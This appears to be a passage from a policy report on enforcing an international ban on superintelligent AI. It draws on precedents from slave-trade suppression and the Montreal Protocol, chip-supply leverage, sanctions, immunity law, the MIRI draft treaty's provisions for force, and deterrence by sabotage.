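Brazil had promised to end the slave trade but barely enforced its own law against it. In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's agreement, and in 1850 British warships attacked them in Brazilian harbours. Brazil passed an effective law that September. The number of enslaved people arriving fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851, although historians disagree about how much of the fall was due to British force and how much to Brazilian politics.

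The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade killed about 5,000 Britons and cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year, mostly in lost business. Few governments have sacrificed so much to enforce a ban abroad, and the campaign still took six decades.

The mixed courts may be the most useful part of this precedent for AI. A host state that will not extradite a researcher might still let a joint court decide whether to confiscate undeclared chips. Losing the chips could end the project without the state having to send a citizen to a foreign prison.

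| Tool | Leverage | Legal basis | Main failure | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal trade ban | Access to members' markets and supplies | The treaty, though it may conflict with trade rules | Smuggling | Denying chips and banning AI services |
| FATF lists | Access to foreign banks | No treaty; members' own banking laws | Little effect on isolated or powerful states | Listing countries with weak AI laws |
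| Proliferation Security Initiative | Control of ports and ship registers | National law and the flag state's consent | China has not joined | Quick inspections at trading hubs |
| Slave-trade suppression | Naval power and money | Treaties, and later British law without consent | Traders used the American flag | Joint courts that confiscate chips |

### Why chips give a coalition leverage

AI developers depend on very few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of their chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of them and dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the high-speed memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

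MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies formed a coalition, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, and that a coalition could halt all production as a last resort. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never had this much control over supply, because many chemical companies could make CFCs.

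### What MIRI proposes for non-parties

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to ASI without supervision. Parties would also deny outsiders chip-making equipment and check that outsiders were not renting the coalition's computers for banned work. A country that joined could use these computers for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

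Parties would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties. By Barrett's reasoning, this threat is credible because companies inside the coalition would want protection from competitors that ignored its rules. Denying chips to non-parties is less credible because it costs the coalition's own companies sales. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in its 2025 financial year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

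An import ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but computer code or a drug design may carry no sign that a banned model helped produce it, just as a circuit board in the 1990s might carry no sign that it had been cleaned with CFCs. The ban would work best against companies that sell AI openly under their own names.

MIRI mentions visa bans as another way to put pressure on countries that already have many chips. The bans could be uncomfortable for officials whose children study abroad. But if they also covered researchers, they would make it harder for a disillusioned scientist to leave the project, so a coalition would need an exception for people who wanted to defect.

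The draft's duty not to assist banned research would still apply to citizens of member states who moved to a non-party. In October 2022 the United States adopted a narrower rule of this kind, which barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The rule worked so quickly because these people wanted to keep their jobs and be able to go home. Such a rule would have less effect on someone who had settled permanently in a haven.

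The draft could also adopt the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules. A government that refused to sign for domestic political reasons might still obey the training limits and admit inspectors. If the coalition let such a government buy supervised chips, that government would have less reason to build its own chip industry or turn to smugglers.

### How chip denial leaks

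American restrictions on selling AI chips to China have been a partial test since 2022. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The recent prosecutions show that the smuggling continued after 2024. Chinese companies have also avoided the restrictions legally, by renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres.

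Even 10,000 smuggled chips, the lowest estimate, would be enough for a serious project. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the smuggled chips were as powerful as H100s, they could do that much computing in about five days, on the optimistic assumptions used earlier.

China is also building its own chip industry. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the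 project thought 2030 was more realistic. Export restrictions have probably slowed China, but they have also given it a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers.

Better algorithms also weaken chip denial, because the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year and can fall faster than a haven's chips wear out. If half of the chips fail over three years while the computing needed falls 27-fold, the remaining chips can do 13.5 times as much useful work as the full stock could at the start.

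Progress would be slower if the coalition stopped its own research, since a haven would have to find most of the improvements itself. Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut computing needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. The coalition might get little warning of another such jump.

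Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will keep working as computing needs fall, so a coalition that started early would have fewer untracked chips to find later.

### Strict penalties and wide membership

Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually mean to keep their promises. When governments fail, it is often because a rule is unclear, they lack money or skilled officials, or change takes time. Sanctions are costly and seldom used, so Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, discussion and technical help.

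George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance might mean only that treaties required very little. Governments can easily obey a treaty that requires only what they would have done anyway. The more a treaty makes them change, the more they gain by cheating, and the stronger the penalties have to be.

Each side describes some of the states an AI ban would have to deal with. A country without AI companies would give up little and might break the rules only because it had no trained inspectors, so help would do more good than a fine. A country that expected ASI to make it dominant would give up far more, and advice would be unlikely to stop it.

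When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its Montreal Protocol deadline for ending CFC production, other parties to the treaty restricted its trade in the gases, and international donors helped pay for the phase-out. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000.

Barrett thinks both sides gave too little attention to countries that never join or decide to leave. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for example, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period, or leave. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Barrett also warns that governments facing tough penalties may weaken the treaty's rules in advance to make sure the penalties never apply to them.

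### When a larger fine drives a state out

A small example shows how a fine can be too low or too high. Suppose a state can join a ban and comply, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. All the figures are invented and in billions of dollars. Membership is worth 10 more than staying out, and complying costs 4. A cheat avoids that cost and gains another 6. Enforcers have a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, but also a 10 percent chance of wrongly punishing an honest member. If the fine is F, the three choices are worth:

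- comply: 10 − 4 − 0.1F = 6 − 0.1F
- cheat: 10 + 6 − 0.5F = 16 − 0.5F
- stay out: 0

| Fine | Comply | Cheat | Stay out | Best choice for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Cheat |
| 40 | 2 | −4 | 0 | Comply |
| 80 | −2 | −24 | 0 | Stay out |

The fine has to be above 25 to deter cheating and below 60 to keep the state in. At 80, even an honest government would rather stay out than risk being fined by mistake.

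More accurate inspections widen this range. If the chance of punishing an honest member fell to 5 percent, the state would accept any fine up to 120. Pressure on outsiders also widens the range. If chip denial and import bans lowered the payoff from staying out to −5, the state would accept a fine of 80, because complying would leave it at −2. A coalition that wants strict penalties therefore needs reliable evidence and meaningful pressure on non-members.

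A government that expected huge gains from ASI could still pursue it openly from outside the coalition, where fines on members would not apply. The coalition would then have to rely mainly on keeping chips away from that government.

### A coalition without the United States or China

Scher and colleagues consider both countries essential and expect that together they could bring in almost every other state. Each country's absence would cause a different problem.

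A coalition without China could still include all the leading chip suppliers, but China has its own factories and a large stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that place about 1.1 million frontier AI chips in China without linking them to particular owners. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths. The coalition could probably slow Chinese AI, but its members would be giving up the same technology while China kept working on it. American voters and companies would be unlikely to accept that for long.

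Without the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory cut off most new chips, but they could not remove the millions already in American data centres. They would also be confronting a country that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on for their defence, and ASML depends on light sources that it makes in California. A ban without the United States would probably have the same weakness as Britain's slave patrols, since companies could escape it by moving to the largest country outside it.

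Existing treaties have often made allowances for a powerful outsider. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) notes that the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, the Montreal Protocol and the treaty on endangered species all restrict trade with non-parties. But the Basel Convention lets members make separate deals with outsiders, and the United States, which has never ratified it, still trades waste with many members. An AI coalition that made similar exceptions for chips would lose most of its leverage.

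A coalition without the United States or China could still hinder private projects. Its members could pass matching criminal laws, agree to extradite or prosecute suspects, and inspect cargo at their airports, which would leave a group like the Khan network with fewer places to work. But the coalition could not stop the American and Chinese companies that lead the field. The Montreal Protocol also began with only some countries, but they included the United States and most of Western Europe, which made most of the ozone-depleting gases.

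## Responding when a government runs the project itself

Trade bans and chip denial work best on a government that gains little from the project it shelters. A government that runs the project itself has usually decided that success is worth major sacrifices, and it controls the police and courts that would have to act against the staff. Other states may therefore have no obvious way to use even excellent evidence.

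In January 1961, governments were debating how to detect secret tests under a proposed ban on nuclear testing. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US government's arms control agency, pointed out in an article called "After Detection—What?" that detection would not deter a government that thought it could discourage, avoid or absorb the response.

Iklé's study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), examined how world opinion and the injured country might react to a violation. He expected little from most reactions, as Brad Roberts explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). He thought that the public would forget quickly, that sanctions would restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop sanctions to protect its other dealings with the violator.

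Iklé also distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return both sides to the position they would have been in without the treaty. Iklé argued that these are a weak deterrent, because a government that cheats gains if it escapes notice and ends up no worse off than before if it is caught. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, but the injured countries have to pay for them and risk a faster arms race.

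For a ban on ASI, a restorative response, in which other countries resume the banned activity themselves, could be worse than none. A country that answers a secret nuclear test by resuming its own tests recovers some security, but a coalition that answered a covert AI project by restarting its own research would, by the reasoning behind the ban, create a second danger.

### Immunity and arrest warrants

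In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the Congolese foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited the killing of Tutsis. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. In February 2002 the court ruled by 13 votes to 3 that the warrant was illegal, and it ordered Belgium to cancel it. A serving foreign minister has full immunity from other countries' criminal courts, even for war crimes, because an arrest would stop the minister from doing the job. The same rule protects presidents and prime ministers.

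A leader's own country can still prosecute them or waive their immunity, and some international courts can try serving leaders. Foreign courts have more freedom once a leader has left office. In 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, over a chemical attack. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he had been in power at the time. Rebels had since overthrown him, so judges could issue a new warrant, but he was living in Russia.

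Scientists and junior officials have a narrower immunity that covers only official acts, and many states reject it for the worst crimes. In 1999 Britain's House of Lords held that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, could not claim immunity for torture committed after the countries involved had joined the Torture Convention. An AI treaty could similarly state that working for a government gives researchers no immunity from trial.

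The International Criminal Court (ICC) does not recognise immunity for its members' leaders, but it has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. Their record is uneven:

- **Omar al-Bashir**, then president of Sudan, visited several member countries after the court issued a warrant in 2009. South Africa let him fly home in 2015 despite a local court's order. Soldiers overthrew him in 2019 but did not send him to The Hague.
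- **Vladimir Putin** stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, soon after the court issued a warrant for him. He then visited two member countries, Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025, and neither arrested him.
- **Benjamin Netanyahu**, the Israeli prime minister, visited Hungary in April 2025, five months after the court issued a warrant for him. Hungary welcomed him and announced that it would leave the court. The United States has imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges.
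- **Rodrigo Duterte**, a former Philippine president, is the exception. Police arrested him in Manila in March 2025, almost three years after he left office, and flew him to The Hague. ICC judges held a hearing on the charges in February 2026.

Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor, who no longer had a reason to protect him. Like Duterte, a leader running a secret AI project would have little to fear from a warrant while in office, and might expect artificial superintelligence to keep the government in power.

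### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. Former insiders estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

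In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check. It lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but no member did, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action there.

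Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided better evidence after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, privately in 1990. They imposed no penalty, partly because they were negotiating arms cuts and German reunification with him. Iklé had predicted this kind of reluctance.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States that year and described the programme's full extent. American, British and Russian officials then agreed to visit one another's sites. Roberts lists this arrangement among the improvised responses to violations. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. Since 2021 the US government has said that Russia still has an offensive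 programme, which Russia denies.

The first protest based on firm evidence therefore came 11 years after the outbreak. It helped close part of the programme, though the collapse of the Soviet Union probably did more.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

Reports that Syria's government was using chemical weapons against rebels began in December 2012. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Barack Obama, who had called chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, threatened air strikes. Within weeks Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile. International teams removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

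This response took only nine months and achieved a great deal, but Syria had not declared everything. Its forces used chlorine from 2014 and sarin again in 2017. Investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the government for four attacks, including one on the town of Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over the attacks and a proposal to refer Syria to the ICC.

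The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017 after a chemical attack, and struck again with Britain and France a year later after another. Reported chemical attacks then became rare, although by then the government had also recaptured much of the territory where it had used chemical weapons.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a veto. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, four years after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Assad still did not cooperate. Inspectors got better access only after he fell in December 2024. At that time they suspected that Syria had more than 100 undeclared sites.

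### Iran's enriched uranium

An Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, more than four years after the disclosure. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

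Tougher sanctions on oil and banking helped bring about a deal with Iran in July 2015. Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. This lengthened the time it would have needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran started breaking the deal's limits a year later. Sanctions are much less effective if the target expects them to continue even when it complies.

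On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

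The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026) or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The stockpile was about 440 kg, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further (Al-Monitor, *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges*, 2026).

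UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, this time also seeking regime change, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the war has since killed thousands of people. A ceasefire in April and a preliminary agreement in June did not last. According to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, in November the United States was blockading Iranian ports and threatening more strikes, while a senior Iranian official repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country. Talks had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

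### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and ended after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

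North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for the second time in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but the UN's position did not slow the weapons programme. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions only after a nuclear test in October 2006. By 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

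Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties were too weak to stop North Korea. Their draft would require a departing state to give a year's notice and remove or disable its AI chips before leaving, but a government that wanted to use the chips would probably refuse.

| Programme | First serious suspicion | Response | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Private protest, 1990 | 11 years | Partial closure, no penalty |
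| Syrian chemical weapons | Reported attacks, 2012 | Threat of strikes and disarmament plan, 2013 | 9 months | 1,300 tonnes destroyed, but attacks resumed |
| Iranian enrichment | Exiles' disclosure, 2002 | UN sanctions, 2006 | 4 years | Contributed to the 2015 deal |
| Iranian enrichment | Exiles' disclosure, 2002 | Air strikes, 2025 | 23 years | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |
| North Korean nuclear weapons | Inspectors' findings, 1992 | Freeze in return for aid, 1994 | 2 years | Eight-year pause in plutonium production |
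| North Korean nuclear weapons | Inspectors' findings, 1992 | UN sanctions, 2006 | 14 years | Weapons programme continued |

Even the nine months in the Syrian case would be too long for many AI projects, since a large hidden cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within days.

### Getting around the veto

The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto either. So the United States and China could each block action against their own AI projects or those of their allies.

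The 2015 Iran deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could use a veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the procedure restored the legal duty to apply the sanctions without securing those two countries' cooperation.

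An AI treaty could include sanctions that took effect automatically in the same way, but the United States and China would have to agree in advance to penalties they could not block. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Getting the two countries to accept even the ban would therefore be unprecedented, and accepting automatic penalties would be a further concession.

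Roberts argues that responses are also often weak because governments seldom do much about violations that do not threaten them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's weapons. If supporters of the ban are right, an ASI project would threaten every country. That ought to make it easier to assemble a coalition, provided governments believe in the danger.

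### Force under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows members to use force against a project that other measures have not stopped. It calls this a "Protective Action" and sets out roughly the following steps:

1. A member must have credible evidence that a state or private group is trying to build ASI in breach of the draft's rules, or is about to. The target does not have to be a member.
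2. The member first tries measures such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It can skip these in an emergency.
3. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians where practical.
4. It publishes a statement that identifies the target, explains the purpose and says what would end the action. It can delay this for security reasons.
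5. It stops when the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, when the project surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the member itself decides that the threat has passed.
6. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

The draft forbids using such an action to seize territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

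A single member can act without the council's permission, because the review comes afterwards. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and Article XII does not bar a country from reviewing its own strike. A small state whose data centre China had bombed might reasonably doubt that the review would be fair.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The strikes show how difficult it could be to end an action under these rules. The coalition would need inspectors to certify that the work had stopped, but a government that has just been bombed may keep them out. The second attack on Iran also aimed at regime change, which Article XII forbids. A written limit might make leaders more cautious, but it could not stop a war from expanding.

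The list of targets is also incomplete. It includes chips and facilities but leaves unclear whether members may kill researchers. Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, so the omission could matter. Explicitly banning such killings would protect researchers and might make some more willing to defect.

In reply to objections to including force at all, Scher and colleagues argue that states will take military action for their own security whatever a treaty says. Most treaties leave this unstated, but Scher and colleagues think stating it openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to set conditions.

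### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers can already deter one another without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to disable the project. China might be destroyed if the Americans lost control of the system, and the Americans might be able to dominate China if they kept control. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by trying to build superintelligence.

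A state could begin with espionage and move to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

They also doubt that a government could protect its project. Missiles can hit data centres above ground. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave them vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also attack during construction.

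Unlike a ban, MAIM leaves states free to develop AI until a rival considers the work intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would stop. They also expect states to break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. Article XII could supply that threat.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and reports several common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has many civilian uses, private companies do much of the research, and the work is hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful because it helps show where the two technologies differ. One difference weakens MAIM in particular. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas a state that wants to stop ASI has to act before the project succeeds, on much less certain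 evidence.

MAIM also works poorly against a small covert project. Saboteurs cannot threaten a site they have not found, and the argument about missiles and buried data centres assumes that the site is very large. MAIM would work even less well if better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needed.

### Preventive force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test is that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming", with no alternative and no time to deliberate. It comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada.

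Training an AI model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and a project that may succeed in two years does not meet the *Caroline* test. Article XII claims that the scale and speed of the threat may require earlier action in self-defence. Some governments, including Britain's, take a broader view of imminence and consider whether there will be a later chance to act. This view would help a state that could show a dangerous system was nearly finished, but it gives much less support to bombing a data centre before training begins.

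In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq wanted it for weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret weapons programme. Governments reacted less firmly to the 2026 attack on Iran. British ministers avoided saying whether it was legal but refused to join offensive action, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*.

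Cyber sabotage is not clearly legal either. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically destroyed centrifuges. An operation that only corrupted a training run would be harder to classify, and states disagree about when such interference is illegal.

Article XII cannot change these rules, because duties under the Charter override those in other treaties. Members might argue that they had consented in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent would still count if the government objected at the time of the strike. A non-member has not consented, so a strike on it would need another legal basis. The promise not to retaliate could still be useful among members, since it would reduce the chance that one strike drew other powers into a war.

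### Mistakes and unclear limits

Intelligence about weapons is sometimes wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, but Roberts notes that critics remained unconvinced of the link. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

Rare violations make mistakes more likely. Suppose that analysts examine 200 suspicious data centres, of which 10 contain covert ASI projects. The figures are invented. If the analysts correctly identify 90 percent of the covert projects and wrongly accuse 10 percent of the innocent sites, they will accuse

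10 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.1 = 9 + 19 = 28 sites.

Only 9 of the 28 suspected sites, about a third, actually have a banned project. If an independent inspection with the same accuracy follows, about 10 sites remain under suspicion, and 8 of them have one. A coalition would therefore have good reason to demand an inspection before a strike. Supporters of force could reply that bombing an innocent data centre is a smaller mistake than letting one real project finish, but that argument is less convincing if the strike starts a war.

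To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, possibly using AI inspectors that report whether a site is complying without revealing its secrets. They also want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities.

Governments would still have to agree on what should trigger an attack. Handing AI research over to AI systems is an obvious candidate, but companies do this gradually, so it is unclear which step should count. A government that waits for better evidence may act too late, while one that sets its limit lower than its rival realises may attack a project the rival thought was acceptable.

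The MIRI draft has clearer limits. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would clearly break a limit of 10^24, but few people would think it proportionate to bomb a country over it, since a Chinese company had completed a larger run by early 2025. The draft leaves states to judge how large a violation would justify force. Its ban on restricted research is even less suitable as a trigger for force, since experts may disagree about whether an experiment is illegal.

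### Violators with nuclear weapons

Governments have been reluctant to attack countries that could do them great harm. American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994, but decided against both. In 1994 they feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Both countries now have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack far more dangerous.

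The countries with the largest AI industries, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. A coalition could bomb a data centre in a weak state with some hope of limiting the war, but bombing one in Nevada or Inner Mongolia could lead to a nuclear exchange. Threats of force are therefore least credible against the governments most able to build ASI.

Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to accept limited military action as a last resort. They argue that the option must exist to deter governments that wrongly think ASI would benefit them. But such a government may also regard a strike as an unprovoked attack and respond accordingly.

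Hendrycks and colleagues would rely more on covert sabotage, which carries less risk of escalation. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not realise that anyone has interfered. This secrecy weakens deterrence by punishment, because a government cannot fear a response it does not know about. Repeated failures could still delay the project and make it seem less likely to succeed. The victim would probably improve its security eventually, and the saboteurs would then need another way in.

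Governments could also agree to let each other shut down their chips. Finke describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that one government could halt a violator's work by withholding its key. Finke expects that without such a system, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Governments would have to install these controls while they still trusted the agreement, because one that had already decided to cheat would not give its rivals access.

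## What the AI proposals provide for enforcement

The main proposals for restricting advanced AI contain far more rules about chips and training runs than about suspects. They also differ on who would enforce the rules. The MIRI draft agreement relies on governments, led by the United States and China. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, begins with national regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let government safety institutes pause dangerous training. The economist Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties would pay private informants to prove violations.

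| Task | MIRI draft | National regulators | Conditional treaty | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common crime | Partial: penalties for restricted research, prison optional | Partial: each country writes its own licensing law | Partial: shared audit rules | Good under a treaty, otherwise national |
| Jurisdiction | Partial: each state at home | Weak: each regulator at home | Weak: each signatory at home | Depends on who adopts the law |
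| Evidence | Good for detection, weak for trials | Partial: mostly from licensed companies | Partial: audits and mutual checks | Good where insiders can report safely |
| Custody | No extradition clause | Weak: arrests at home | Weak: aimed at training runs, not suspects | Unnecessary if a court can collect the fine |
| Pressure on host states | Good: chip denial, sanctions, visa bans | Partial: international institutions in a later phase | Partial: incentives to join | Partial: loss of foreign assets and customers |
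| Response to a state's own project | Sanctions and force, but two countries hold vetoes | Partial: international oversight in a later phase | Weak: a state can ignore a pause order | Very weak |

The proposals are weakest overall on custody, although custody accounted for most of the drop in the expected penalty when a project moved abroad. Only the bounty scheme offers a way to punish someone who is not in custody.

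### What the MIRI draft requires of each state

Paragraph 4 of Article VIII bans assisting prohibited research, so A cannot use the chips' location in C as an excuse. But the paragraph covers only research that nobody may do, not "controlled" research, which is legal under supervision. If A's company paid for controlled research to be done unsupervised in a country outside the agreement, A might not be in breach. The paragraph also binds governments, not individuals, so national law has to make such assistance a crime.

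Article IX requires each member to assign a domestic agency to penalise restricted research. The article leaves prison optional, and it has two other limits that matter across borders. First, it requires penalties only for restricted research, the vaguest of the draft's offences. Members must also prevent oversized training runs and undeclared chip clusters, which are much easier to prove, but the draft lets each member decide how to punish them. Second, the duty to penalise covers only "domestic researchers and organizations", so a member does not clearly have to punish a citizen who does the work in a haven, or a foreign suspect who lands at its airport.

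Other parts of Article IX would work without a trial. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme could offer good salaries to researchers even in a country that would never extradite them.

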